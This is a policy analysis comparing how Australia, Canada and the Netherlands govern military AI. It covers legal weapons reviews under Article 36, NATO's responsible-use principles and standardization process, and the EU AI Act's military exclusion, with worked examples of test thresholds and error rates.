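Commentators have focused on this lack of detail. The Conversation's *Australia’s new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) describes the policy as closer to a statement of intent than a plan. The policy names testing as a key control but does not explain how anyone will test military AI, and it offers little detail on resources, monitoring, compliance or how the army, navy and air force will carry it out. The article contrasts this with Britain, which has appointed officers for responsible AI in each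 part of its defence ministry and published a progress report in 2025.

The department may well have more detailed instructions that it hasn't published, as it does for weapons reviews. It has also tasked its Defence AI Centre with developing ways to monitor compliance. But officers can't use a procedure they haven't seen. An article on The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to make a decision, with no written doctrine and no explained procedure. The commander invents a process that turns out to be right, but the article warns that the next commander might not be so lucky. It supports the policy in principle but argues that the standards for applying it in operations are lacking.

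Money for AI systems is arriving faster than such standards. *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026), published on The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, counts A$12–15 billion for uncrewed systems in the government's investment plan. It counts billions more for air-battle and surveillance networks that shorten the time between detecting something and responding to it. The article proposes fixed points at which a decision-support system must wait for human review, and a way to audit high-stakes decisions made with AI. Either measure would give testers something definite to check, such as whether the software waits for that review.

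The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026) makes the opposite complaint about Australia's policy. It defends AI-enabled electronic warfare systems, which can find and disrupt the radio links that control drones, and recalls a 2025 exercise in Estonia in which about ten operators with cheap drones put two NATO battalions out of action in half a day. The policy requires the relationship between an AI system's inputs and outputs to be traceable, which could be difficult for a jammer that adapts to signals within moments. The two criticisms are compatible because, without a test for traceability, a cautious official may block a useful jammer that nobody can show complies, while a less cautious one may approve a poor system based on a few log files.

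The department says the policy implements the REAIM summit texts of 2023 and 2024 and the Political Declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. It drew the policy's principles from Australia's civilian ethics framework and government AI policy. According to The Conversation, they are broadly in line with the British and American principles, but Australia wrote this policy itself and can tighten it without asking an ally.

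### Canada: a strategy and the rules it promised

Canada has broader aims and looser obligations. *The Department of National Defence and Canadian Armed Forces Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) commits both organisations to becoming "AI-enabled" by 2030. It acknowledges that each command was pursuing AI separately, with no roadmap to coordinate the work. One of its five lines of effort covers ethics, safety and trust. This one obliges project teams to build ethical, equity and security requirements into every stage from design to retirement, and to give them the same weight as technical problems. Teams must also justify and document any decision to have AI support human judgement.

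In 2024, the department had not yet put in place most of what it needed to do this. It planned ethics principles, a risk framework and operating practices for the whole life of a system, and an implementation directive to assign responsibilities and deadlines. A new AI Centre would lead much of this work, supply checklists, standards and processes for adopting AI, and serve as a hub for testing and evaluation. How much the strategy constrains the department's use of AI depends on whether any of those later documents sets a requirement that a system can fail.

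Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making governs how departments use software to make or support decisions, and the defence department has committed to following it where it applies. But the strategy acknowledges that some military uses may fall outside the policies of the Treasury Board, which issues such directives. In those cases, senior managers across the department have to work out guidance together. A military system can therefore have fewer ready-made rules than one that processes benefit claims, even though it can do much more harm.

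Under Canada's strategy, applications involving lethal force "must always retain the human in the loop", which goes further than anything in the Australian policy. Australia leaves the choice of control model to the Accountable Officer, and its examples range from direct human supervision to machines that work with other machines. The Dutch position lies between the two. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Defensie Strategie Data Science en AI 2023-2027* leaves people responsible for setting a system's goals and its legal and ethical limits. It also supports an international ban on autonomous weapons that cannot be used in accordance with international law, and regulation of the rest.

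The strictness of the Canadian rule depends on what "in the loop" means, which the strategy doesn't define. The Dutch strategy mentions the Goalkeeper, a ship's gun for shooting down incoming missiles, as a defensive system that can recognise and track targets by itself. Such a gun must react within seconds, so it may be useless if a human has to approve each shot. But the Canadian rule would exclude very little if a sailor only had to switch the gun on. Testers could measure compliance with either definition once someone had chosen one.

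The strategy also expects public scrutiny of any AI that Canadian forces use on operations, including systems and AI-generated information from allies, and asks commanders to ensure these comply with Canadian law and policy. This is a sound rule for a fast follower, but it is demanding because a partner's intelligence report may not show that software wrote part of it.

One of the strategy's examples shows that Canada can produce its own test evidence. In 2018, its navy asked government researchers whether sensor data could predict breakdowns on its ships. The researchers took three years of readings from four systems, including the diesel engines and gearboxes. They labelled each stretch of data as normal or as coming before a failure, using repair logs to confirm the failures, and trained neural networks to tell the two apart. In the first results, the networks predicted the need for repairs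 up to a week ahead 75% of the time, with some false alarms.

That was enough to justify further tests, and the researchers treated it that way. It would not be enough to accept the software, because the strategy gives no false alarm rate. Suppose the four systems on a ship have eight failures a year, of which the software predicts six, and about 200 weekly readings without a failure. If the software raises a false alarm in 10% of those readings, the crew gets 20 false alarms along with six real ones and will probably start to ignore them. At 1%, the crew gets only two false alarms, though the software still predicts the same 75% of failures. A national test rule would have to require both the share of failures predicted and the false alarm rate, even for software that has nothing to do with weapons.

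The department also wants decisions about AI made at the lowest appropriate level, and more tolerance of failure during experiments. Local units know their own needs, and failures do less harm in protected trials. But a unit that can adopt a tool by itself can also put it to a riskier use than its developers intended, such as using a summary tool to prepare intelligence briefings. Someone has to decide when an experiment has become an operational system, and the promised risk framework should cover that decision.

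### The Netherlands: an audit framework and an open question

The Dutch strategy describes the ministry's shortcomings at least as candidly as the Canadian one. In 2023 the ministry had not yet made responsibility for using AI part of its routines, and staff could still dispute who owned a dataset or answered for its quality. The ministry planned to supervise algorithms better, develop norms for auditing them, and write guidelines for documenting how they work, which choices their makers made and how staff use them. The milestones for this work are in an internal roadmap that changes constantly, so outsiders can't easily judge progress.

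An audit framework could be stronger than a list of principles, because an auditor has to check the system against set norms. The value of the audit would depend on whether those norms require only complete documentation, as a process standard does, or also test results for each type of weather.

The Dutch ministry also wants a leading role in international standards and certification. Three years later, members of parliament asked about the country's progress. In written answers of 19 May 2026, published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026), ministers reported that the defence ministry was working on responsible ways to acquire AI and was still investigating how to verify and validate military AI for safe use. The Netherlands has therefore hosted international diplomacy on responsible military AI before settling how to test its own systems.

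Two members, Jagtenberg and El Boujdaini of the liberal party D66, asked whether the government agreed that the country should set its own standards for military AI and not leave them to outside powers. The ministers didn't answer yes or no. They pointed to international law, which applies in full to military AI, and to NATO's Principles of Responsible Use, which the Netherlands endorses. They added that new international agreements would work only if the states that develop the most advanced AI took part. That is a reasonable point about treaties, but it doesn't explain why the Netherlands would have to wait for the United States or China before setting an acceptance threshold for its own drones.

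The ministers gave more encouraging answers about data. They said that most of the data used to train the ministry's models comes from the ministry and stays under its control. A country that holds its own data can use some of it for blind tests of purchased software. The ministers also promised technical measures to validate a model's output before operational use, such as running it in a simulation. But they conceded that suitable military training data is scarce, and said that they were exploring synthetic data and European partnerships. A shortage would make it harder to keep the training and verification sets separate.

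### The three sets of rules side by side

| | Australia | Canada | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main public documents | Policy settings, March 2026 | AI strategy, 2024 | Data science and AI strategy, 2023–2027; ministers' answers, May 2026 |
| Binding force | Requirements for the department and the forces, below the level of a statute | Strategy, with a directive to follow | Strategy, with frameworks and guidelines to follow |
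| Accountable person | An Accountable Officer at each stage, with documented handovers | Staff must know their responsibilities; an accountability framework was to follow | The ministry planned to assign ownership of data and algorithms |
| Test duty | "Robust" testing as a control, with no stated method | Validation and certification as part of the life cycle; the AI Centre was to supply tools | Validation before operational use, with the method still under study |
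| Numerical thresholds | None | None | None in the ministers' answers; norms for audits planned |
| Outside oversight | Parliamentary committees, the auditor-general and intelligence watchdogs | A security committee of parliamentarians, an intelligence review agency and the privacy commissioner | Parliament, through questions to ministers |
| Stated origin of the principles | Civilian Australian principles; REAIM texts and the Political Declaration | Federal and international best practice, with NATO's principles among the standards to integrate | International law and NATO's principles |

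Australia has the clearest national rule, mainly because its policy makes a particular official responsible. Canada has the firmest wording on lethal force. None of the three countries has published a numerical pass-fail limit for a system. Secrecy explains part of this, since an enemy could exploit a published error limit. It doesn't explain why the documents also omit who must set the limit for each system, when they must set it, and who may waive it, because a ministry could publish these rules without revealing the limits.

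The missing procedure also affects purchases. If the buyer has set no limit before the supplier presents its results, the supplier's own target becomes the default standard. Officials then have to justify a stricter one, usually close to the delivery date.

Outside oversight helps only indirectly. Australia's auditor-general can examine how the defence department spent its money, and Canada's review agencies can investigate intelligence activities. Dutch members of parliament obtained a useful admission by asking a question. But these bodies mostly examine policies or past conduct, and nothing in the three countries' AI documents requires their approval before a system enters service, so that decision stays within each ministry.

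Who interprets the principles matters more than where they came from. An Australian officer loses no freedom because "reliable" also appears on NATO's list. A country becomes dependent when an ally or a supplier decides what the word means for a particular drone, and the three countries' documents do little to prevent this.

### The duty to review a new weapon

International law sets a more definite requirement. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. SIPRI (2017), the Stockholm peace research institute, says the purpose is to prevent the use of unlawful weapons by checking them before they reach an armed conflict. The article covers weapons a state buys as well as those it develops, because the text reproduced by the International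 Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes the words "acquisition or adoption".

Article 36 obliges a state to examine a weapon in advance. It does not legally require informed human judgement in targeting, although the June 2026 article in The Strategist attributes that requirement to it. The rules on choosing targets are elsewhere in the law of armed conflict. A reviewer who applies those rules to a weapon may well conclude that it is lawful only under close human supervision.

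A buyer can't rely on the seller's review. The protocol places the duty to review on each state that is party to it, and the United States isn't one. *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (Goussac and Liivoja, 2026) explains that the United States reviews weapons under national policy, without conceding that a treaty or customary law obliges it to. American lawyers also apply the law that binds the United States, while all three middle powers have accepted some weapons bans that it has not. The intended use may differ too, and the ICRC's guide to these reviews advises that a weapon can't be assessed separately from how its users expect to employ it. An American finding that a loitering drone is lawful over open desert is therefore of little use to a Dutch lawyer reviewing the same drone for use in a town.

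The American file can still save the Dutch reviewer work. It may contain accuracy tests, descriptions of the fuse and warhead, or measurements of fragments, which the reviewer can reuse as technical evidence because the physics is the same in both countries. The reviewer still has to make a new legal argument.

Article 36 doesn't prescribe a procedure, so each country has its own. An internal Australian Department of Defence rule, released after a freedom-of-information request, requires staff to consult the department's lawyers, Defence Legal, at every formal decision point in acquiring a new or materially modified weapon. The weapon must undergo a legal review before it enters service. In Canada, military lawyers in the Office of the Judge Advocate General conduct the reviews. The Netherlands has long relied on a standing advisory committee that reports to the defence minister.

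Australia's new policy requires legal reviews of AI in weapons, but the protocol already imposed that duty, and the internal rule already made review a condition of entering service. The policy therefore deserves less credit on this point than it gets in The Conversation, which praises the requirement as a commitment that few states have made. The policy does add an instruction to seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity when a weapon contains AI, and to work out at which stages it needs a review. That should help, because lawyers can ask for few changes once the contract is signed.

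Australia has also tried to develop a common method for reviewing autonomous weapons. Its government convened three expert meetings on the subject, in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025. Experts from eight states, including Britain and the United States, took part in the second. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), the report on the Geneva meeting, gives the aim as improving what states do in practice. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* announced that several people in this field were also preparing a guide to good practice. This modest form of leadership suits a middle power, because employing good lawyers costs far less than developing a frontier model and a state can adopt a better review method without waiting for its allies.

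### Software that is not obviously a weapon

The Australian policy ties Article 36 to "AI in weapon systems". A guided missile is clearly a weapon, but a reconnaissance drone that marks vehicles is harder to classify, and a program that ranks targets is harder still. A project manager could read the phrase narrowly and conclude that a decision-support system needs only general legal advice, even though its mistakes can lead to the same deaths as a faulty missile seeker.

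The ICRC interprets the duty as covering weapons in the widest sense and the ways forces use them. Goussac and Liivoja offer a second legal basis, Article 1 common to all four Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect the conventions and ensure respect for them. In their view, a state that fields military AI without checking whether it can be used lawfully has failed to take a reasonable step to prevent violations. This argument is useful for AI because it also covers systems that aren't weapons, such as the program that ranks targets, and changes made after fielding. Article 1 also binds the United States, which is a party to the conventions.

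The argument is persuasive, but a general duty to take reasonable steps gives officials less guidance than an explicit instruction to review. Neither the Australian policy nor the Canadian strategy invokes common Article 1. A ministry could resolve this by ordering a legal review of any software whose output can influence an attack, regardless of how lawyers elsewhere define "weapon".

Such a review would rarely end in a plain yes or no. Goussac and Liivoja point out that the lawfulness of many AI systems depends more on how forces use them than on their design, so reviewers should identify the conditions for lawful use. Buchan (2026) similarly argues that reviews can help inform commanders about using complex technology lawfully. For the drone, a reviewer might allow its marks to guide a search anywhere, but require an analyst to confirm each vehicle from separate evidence before an attack.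 That condition would matter a great deal over the town in the earlier example, where 20 of 38 marks were wrong, but might seldom change a decision over an armoured column in the desert.

### What updates do to a one-time review

Traditional weapons usually stay the same after reviewers approve them, but AI software can change because suppliers keep retraining it. Goussac and Liivoja ask when a modification makes a system new enough to need another review. Australia's internal rule partly addresses this by covering "materially modified" weapons as well as new ones. Deciding which changes are material remains difficult for AI, because a software update of a few megabytes can have a larger effect than a new engine.

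Reviewing every version in full would soon become unworkable. If a supplier releases a new model each month and a full review takes three months, the fourth version will be out by the time the lawyers finish with the first. If they then review the fourth, and continue in this way, the unit will be using a model between three and six months old and will skip two of every three versions, including any that repair a dangerous fault. Commanders facing an enemy who changes tactics every few weeks would be tempted to install the updates without review. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) treats the speed of change in battlefield technology as already familiar from the war in Ukraine.

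*Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020) proposes that people from several disciplines review a weapon repeatedly throughout its life. A legal adviser in the field could assess small operational changes by building on the reviews done before the weapon entered service. For this to work, the first reviewers have to record what they relied on. If they approved the drone because it missed few civilian vehicles in clear weather and an analyst checked every mark, the adviser can ask whether the update changes the error rate, the weather the drone is used in or the analyst's checks.

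The original reviewers could also list the changes that require a full review, such as a new class of target, a new kind of terrain or less human supervision. For other updates, testers would run the new model on a fixed set of withheld scenes, and the lawyers would review it again only if the results fell outside agreed limits. This would connect the legal review to an acceptance threshold. It would also show which countries lack one, because their lawyers couldn't define what counts as a significant decline.

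If a system keeps learning in the field, its version number no longer identifies what was reviewed. Two drones that leave the factory identical may behave differently after a month with different units. A cautious reviewer could approve only a frozen model, which would stay unchanged until testers had checked its replacement. The reviewer could also limit learning to functions with little legal importance, such as saving battery power. An agent with a growing memory is a harder case, because its users may value it for what it has learned since the review.

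### Whether a review gives a power to refuse

A state can't lawfully field a weapon that it could never use in accordance with international law. Reviewers who reach that conclusion have a stronger case than any official who objects to a weapon's cost or quality. But the threshold is high. The law entirely prohibits some weapons, such as those whose effects nobody can direct at a military target, but most unreliable software doesn't fall into that category. A drone that makes errors on 12% of vehicles in snow may be lawful if crews know about the problem and check its marks. The review would then end with conditions of use, and the decision about whether a 12% error rate is acceptable would go back to people whose rules set no maximum.

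Article 36 may give a buyer more power to delay a system than to reject it. The state has to determine whether the weapon is lawful, and for that it needs evidence about what the weapon does. As Goussac and Liivoja observe, private companies hold much of that evidence, and fear of liability, a shortage of technical staff and the usual secrecy can keep it from the reviewers. The duty still rests with the state, so a Dutch or Canadian official can tell a supplier that the law prevents the force from introducing the weapon until the missing test results arrive. That argument is much stronger before the state signs the contract, while the supplier still wants the order, than once soldiers are waiting for the delivery.

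The reviewers are also legal advisers inside the ministry, and they only advise the minister or commander who makes the decision. A determined superior may ask for a second opinion or accept a generous reading of the intended use. The Australian internal rule reduces that risk by making the review a condition of entering service. The rule can't guarantee a critical review, but it prevents project managers from skipping the review and saying they forgot it.

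Public evidence of reviewers using this power on AI is hard to find. The Australian policy, the Canadian strategy and the Dutch ministers' answers do not mention any AI system that a legal review stopped or restricted. This is weak evidence either way, because reviewers may have imposed strict conditions in private, persuaded engineers to change a design before a refusal was needed, or approved everything. Goussac and Liivoja accept that states have legitimate reasons to keep the results and technical details of individual reviews confidential, but recommend that states be more open about how and when they conduct reviews and which standards they apply.

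A ministry could go further and publish, without naming any weapon, how many AI systems its lawyers reviewed each year and how many they approved with conditions, sent back for more evidence or rejected. Annual figures might reveal too much in a country that buys only two or three such systems a year, but a five-year total would avoid most of that problem. Parliament could then see whether the reviews ever change anything, and suppliers would learn whether an incomplete file delays them.

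## NATO and the European Union: from shared principles to test standards

NATO has agreed principles for military AI, created a board to turn them into checks, and begun to assemble a network of test centres. But its published AI strategies set no limit on how often a system may fail. They leave that decision, and much of the testing, to each ally. Canadian and Dutch officials, whose national rules contain no pass-fail limit for AI, will not find one in those strategies either.

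### What the six principles ask of a tester

When allies adopted NATO's first AI strategy in October 2021, they committed to six Principles of Responsible Use for any AI they develop or consider deploying. Lawfulness means complying with national and international law. Responsibility and accountability mean that a human must remain clearly responsible. Applications must also be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and developers must take active steps against unintended bias. The other two principles, reliability and governability, come closest to what an engineer can test.

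The reliability principle requires an application to have an explicit, well-defined use and to be tested for safety, security and robustness in that use for as long as it is in service. For the vehicle-marking drone, a Dutch tester could require a separate count of missed vehicles in rain, snow and clear weather, repeated after each update. The governability principle includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A tester could check whether the operator can disable the marking software in flight and how many seconds that takes. Neither principle sets numerical limits for these tests, so the tester has to supply them.

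Allies agreed to treat the principles as a baseline and noted that some members already had national principles. Certification can follow NATO or national procedures. Canada could therefore set a very strict or a very weak test for its drones without departing from anything it agreed to in 2021.

According to the strategy, the principles draw on allied approaches and on work in international forums. *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024), published by the American trade publication Breaking Defense, finds that they strongly reflect the five principles the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability. NATO's main addition is lawfulness. The resemblance alone is weak evidence that NATO drew on the US list, since few democracies would leave out reliability.

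### The Review Board and its certification standard

NATO established its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022 and gave it the job of turning the principles into procedures. Under the Board's founding text, each member state nominates one person from government, a university, a company or civil society. The Netherlands therefore has as many nominees as the United States, and can nominate a test engineer if it wants the Board to discuss testing.

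One of the Board's key products was to be a certification standard for responsible AI. The founding text specifies a process standard, so a certificate would show that a project team had followed the required steps. It would not show how well the resulting system performs, such as whether a drone can recognise vehicles in snow.

Once issued, the standard binds only the "NATO Enterprise", meaning the alliance's own headquarters, commands and agencies. Allies may choose to use it. Even inside NATO, project owners periodically assess their own adherence to the principles, and the Board has no explicit power under its founding text to stop a project. Under the same text, the Board is not to raise unnecessary barriers to adopting AI quickly. A nominee who wanted a demanding snow test would have to persuade the others that it was necessary.

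The Board started work on the standard on 7 February 2023 and planned to finish by the end of the year, according to NATO (2023). In late November, David van Weel, the Dutch official who then led NATO's work on emerging security challenges, still expected it on time, according to the trade news site C4ISRNET. There is little public information after that. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a set of slides by a NATO adviser dated May 2024, lists the Board's tasks but no finished standard. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO promises "a growing range of standards" without naming this one.

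A public notice that NATO has issued the standard is hard to find. The Board may never have finished it, or NATO may have circulated it internally. Either way, a Dutch drone maker without access to NATO documents can't design its records to fit the standard, but the Dutch defence ministry's nominee could ask to see any draft. Meanwhile, NATO has been fielding its own AI, including its version of the Maven Smart System, which reached full technical operational capability in June 2026, according to NATO (2026).

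Other evidence suggests that allies aren't yet working to common rules. In May 2026 Major General Paul Lynch, the British officer who directs NATO's intelligence policy, warned that AI-enhanced monitoring of adversaries poses huge interoperability challenges. Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) reports his call for early agreement on policies and data standards. Lynch was talking about intelligence sharing, so his remarks don't show whether the certification standard exists.

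### Public rules on data, restricted rules on security

NATO's most measurable public guidance concerns data. In August 2025, NATO approved a public version of its Data Quality Framework, with indicators for accuracy, completeness, consistency, uniqueness, timeliness, validity and granularity (NATO, 2025). In a hypothetical example, a supplier has 2,000 drone pictures that should each have a weather label. If 1,900 have one, the labels are 95% complete. If a reviewer checks 200 labels and finds 190 correct, the labels are about 95% accurate.

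The dataset could score well on both indicators and still be useless for predicting performance in snow, because all 2,000 pictures might show the same Dutch heath in July. The indicators would still help a country that wants to reuse an ally's results. The Canadians who recalculated the drone's error rate for their own winter relied on the supplier's weather labels, and they could have used these two percentages to judge how far to trust those labels.

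Cybersecurity rules are stricter and more secret. NATO uses security accreditation to evaluate systems that process its information. Lithuania's Mykolas Romeris University (2026) describes the three core instruments behind accreditation as classified or restricted. Publicly known requirements include encryption, access controls and incident response. A drone could meet all of these requirements and still mistake tractors for tanks. But accreditation shows that NATO can make systems meet a standard before they are allowed in when it wants to protect its own networks.

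### An American checklist in a NATO version

The Pentagon has helped NATO turn its principles into procedures. In November 2023 it published the Responsible AI Toolkit, an interactive checklist that takes project managers through the relevant laws, regulations, ethics and good practice. A year later Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's director for responsible AI, said his team had developed another version with NATO. The developers adapted the American toolkit to NATO's principles and data life cycle. The NATO version isn't public, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing 'Responsible AI' guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*.

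This is better evidence of inheritance than the similar principles are. A checklist shapes a project's daily work because its questions influence which tests a manager runs and which documents they keep. If no question covers weather, a busy manager may never test in snow. Outsiders cannot judge how much of the American original survived, and NATO staff may have changed much more than the headings.

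Johnson hoped that allies with similar certification processes would eventually accept each other's certificates, so the Americans might not have to recertify a model that an ally had already certified. A Canadian company would benefit because it could certify a product once and sell it in both countries. However, Canadian officials might accept an American certificate without checking it against Canadian conditions. It is also unclear whether Washington still wants such an exchange after its change of policy in 2026.

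NATO already has a more limited form of mutual acceptance that avoids this risk. NATO's *Our Documentation* lists STANAG 4107, under which allies accept each other's government quality assurance. If the Dutch army orders equipment from a factory in Ohio, American government inspectors can check there whether the maker meets the quality requirements that the Dutch set in the contract. Allies could do the same for AI. American testers would run the software on Dutch scenes and send the counts to the Dutch, who would apply their own threshold.

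### The test centres

In 2021 allies wrote only that national AI test centres "could support" NATO's ambitions. One aim of NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 is to establish the core of an alliance-wide landscape for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), using test centres affiliated with the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA). DIANA is NATO's programme for helping companies develop technologies with both civilian and military uses. Herzog and Kunertova (2024), in *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, put the number of its test centres at over 100.

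The number of centres is a poor measure of how much AI testing they can do, because DIANA covers many technologies and a centre may specialise in quantum sensors or underwater acoustics. The 2024 strategy acknowledges that NATO needs to better understand which services, skilled testers and certification bodies exist and how mature they are. Its next product was to be a "baseline recommendation" of good practice, which allies would again be free not to follow.

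Hosting a centre still gives a middle power an unusually good chance to shape test methods. The people who run the first trials choose the scenes and the counting rules, and others may well copy a method that works. A Canadian centre could write the snow protocol for vehicle detection, test other allies' drones and build a library of winter scenes that no supplier has seen. A Dutch centre could do the same for crowded streets and ports. The host would also get evidence for its own purchases, and perhaps results on systems it can't afford to buy.

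The demands on the centre are considerable, however. It needs specialists, security clearances and permission from suppliers to share results. It must also be willing to fail companies' systems in tests, which may be awkward for a centre affiliated with a programme meant to help those companies succeed.

### How a STANAG is made

A test method that one centre uses can become an alliance standard through a NATO standardization agreement (STANAG), a covering document in which allies agree to implement a standard. The technical content usually sits in a separate allied publication. The NATO Standardization Office's *Directive for the Production, Maintenance and Management of NATO Standardization Documents* (2022) sets out the procedure, and a catalogue that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence published in August 2026 still lists this edition as valid.

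If Canada wanted a confidence score of 0.8 on a shared map to mean the same thing whichever ally's drone produced it, it could propose a NATO standard, as any interested party may. The proposal must state the subject, the need and its effect on interoperability, a suggested solution and the urgency. NATO staff then ask allies whether the need is real and whether they are willing and able to do the work. If the answers are discouraging, the responsible committee can drop the proposal.

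If the answers are favourable, the committee approves a task, assigns it to a working group and names a custodian to produce the drafts. The group must first look for a suitable non-NATO standard, such as a civilian one. Failing that, it looks for a NATO standard to modify, and then for a civilian standards body willing to write one jointly. It writes a new NATO standard only as a last resort. The custodian circulates drafts until the group agrees or the committee intervenes.

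Custodianship of a standard suits a small ally because it brings influence and takes a specialist with enough time, which costs far less than a large AI industry. The custodian writes the first draft and can decide, for example, whether predictions with a confidence score of 0.8 must be correct eight times in ten on average or in every type of weather. Other members then have to argue for a change.

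The finished draft goes to national capitals, which can choose among six responses. The examples show what each might mean for the confidence-score standard.

| Response | Possible position on the confidence scores |
|---|---|
| Ratifying and implementing | The country will apply the standard to all its drones now. |
| Ratifying and implementing, with reservations | It will apply the standard now, except to drones it already owns. |
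| Ratifying, future implementation | It will apply the standard once its test range is ready. |
| Ratifying, future implementation, with reservations | It will do so later, and only for drones above a certain weight. |
| Not ratifying | It rejects the standard for its own forces. |
| Not participating | It has no such drones and leaves the matter to others. |

The committee sets criteria in advance for deciding whether NATO may publish the standard. One factor is which allies contribute most to the capability, so American ratification could matter more than Dutch ratification in a field where the United States supplies most of the equipment. If the allies' responses meet the criteria and nobody objects, NATO asks for final consent under a silence procedure, in which an ally that doesn't reply within ten working days is taken to agree. The Netherlands could therefore decline to ratify without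 necessarily stopping the others, but if it objected to publication, the matter would at least go back to the committee.

Reservations let a country protect its own rule, and the country can change its response at any time. They also make the standard less useful. If five allies exempt their older drones, the shared map will again show values of 0.8 with two different meanings, and only an officer who knows about the reservations can tell them apart.

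Ratifying a STANAG doesn't by itself change a country's drones. To apply the standard to equipment, a country may have to write it into its technical specifications and purchasing programmes, and test deliveries for compliance. Each ally reports its own progress. NATO's own bodies don't ratify STANAGs but must implement the relevant ones.

Another rule in the directive makes it difficult to turn an AI safety test into a binding standard. A STANAG has to meet an interoperability requirement, while useful equipment practices unrelated to interoperability go into a STANREC, a recommendation that nobody has to implement. A proposal that drones should miss at most 5% of vehicles in snow could easily end up as a STANREC, because it looks like a matter for each army. The proposal about confidence scores is plainly about interoperability, and if it requires correct scores in all weather, makers will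 have to test in snow anyway. Allies who want a binding safety standard may therefore do better to start with the data they exchange.

Australia can't ratify a STANAG because it isn't a member of NATO. As a partner, it may receive drafts, comment on them and adopt published standards it has access to. The Review Board's founding text provides for nominees only from NATO nations, so Australia has less influence there too.

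### Standards that already cover autonomy

NATO has had standards for unmanned aircraft for years. STANAG 4586 covers the interfaces for controlling drones, and STANAG 4671 covers the airworthiness of larger unmanned aircraft. Herzog and Kunertova point to new STANAGs on aerial and ground robotics. Under the Autonomy Implementation Plan of 2022, which NATO has published in summary, allies are to adopt standards and doctrine for autonomous systems over the longer term.

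The two older standards help a Canadian ground station control a Dutch drone and reduce the chance that a design fault will make an aircraft crash. They weren't meant for checking whether camera software can recognise a truck. A published STANAG on testing machine-learning systems is harder to find, but one may exist. The NATO Standardization Office's *List of Current NATO Standards* (2020) had 1,149 entries, but it left out documents whose security classification kept them off a public website.

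### What the EU adds for the Netherlands

The Netherlands also belongs to the European Union. Finabel (2026), a cooperation body of European armies, explains that the EU's AI Act sets requirements according to an application's risk. The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion reflects the EU treaties. European Student Think Tank's *Blind spots in AI governance* (2025) points out that the treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state and require a unanimous European Council decision for a fully common defence policy.

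The Dutch army could therefore buy the reconnaissance drone without any assessment under the Act. If it later lent the drone to the police to look for stolen cars, the exclusion would not cover that use. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act leaves a gap for military AI entering civilian life* that a check at this point comes too late for regulators to fully examine how the developers collected their data, trained the model or chose their assumptions.

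The Act may still affect military AI indirectly. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) finds that, at first glance, little in civilian AI rules applies directly to defence, but it urges the national security community to engage with them. A company that sells similar software to police forces and armies may keep one set of records for both, because two would cost more. NATO can also adopt civilian standards directly, since its working groups have to consider them before writing their own. European standards bodies are developing technical standards to support the AI Act, and Dutch experts who help write them could influence a future STANAG without attending NATO meetings.

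The EU mainly offers advice on military AI. The European Defence Agency helps member states' defence ministries cooperate, and one of its working groups wrote *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper on developing responsible, ethical and trustworthy systems. The Dutch defence ministry can adopt any part of the white paper without asking an ally, but suppliers can ignore it until a contract refers to it.

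The GLOBSEC US Foundation warns of "unmanaged decoupling" between NATO and the EU. NATO prioritises interoperability, while the EU wants technological sovereignty and a stronger industry of its own. Their data systems and testing frameworks could unintentionally become incompatible. The foundation expects decisions over two to three years to determine the outcome, and proposes building responsibility into the design of systems as a common baseline.

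Purchasing rules show how this could happen. *NATO and the EU*, from the American think tank CEPA, describes an EU defence industry programme that requires at least 65% of component costs to come from the EU or associated countries. Authority over the design must also be inside the bloc. The strategy that NATO leaders endorsed in Ankara in July 2026 is instead meant to keep American, British and Turkish suppliers involved. Since 23 of NATO's 32 members are also in the EU, many defence ministries have to deal with both.

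The Dutch army could have both a European drone whose maker followed the European Defence Agency's advice and an American one tested according to the Pentagon's checklist. Their test results would be hard to compare if the two makers counted errors differently. Having two suppliers would still help the Netherlands, because a ministry can more easily reject a faulty product when it can buy elsewhere.

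A single common standard carries its own risk. *NATO's digital arsenal*, from the European think tank ECFR, warns that whoever defines the standards for interoperability will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces. This risk is greatest when the standard describes one company's software architecture, and much smaller when it sets a common method of counting errors.

### Whether voluntary standards change anything

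Sceptics have a strong case that the certification standard would make little difference. It was to specify the steps to follow but not the performance a system must reach. Allies don't have to use it, and nobody outside NATO can easily tell whether it exists. Such a standard would add little for countries that already test carefully and would not require careless ones to change.

The usual reply is that a voluntary standard can become compulsory later, through defence planning and purchasing. Under the NATO Defence Planning Process, each ally receives capability targets, which describe the forces and equipment it should provide. The 2022 directive requires allies to implement standards in line with their ratification responses and these targets. The targets can also lead to new standards. If agreed planning requirements call for one, allies can't reject the request at committee level, because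 they have already endorsed it at a higher level. The revised AI strategy calls for measurable steps to integrate AI through the same process.

A small ally has limited power to resist its targets. NATO agrees them by "consensus minus one", so a country can't veto its own package if all the others support it. *Between the Berlaymont and the Glass Palace* (2026), by the Dutch think tank HCSS, discusses aligning NATO and EU defence planning. Without alignment, the Netherlands could receive two sets of priorities that call for different equipment.

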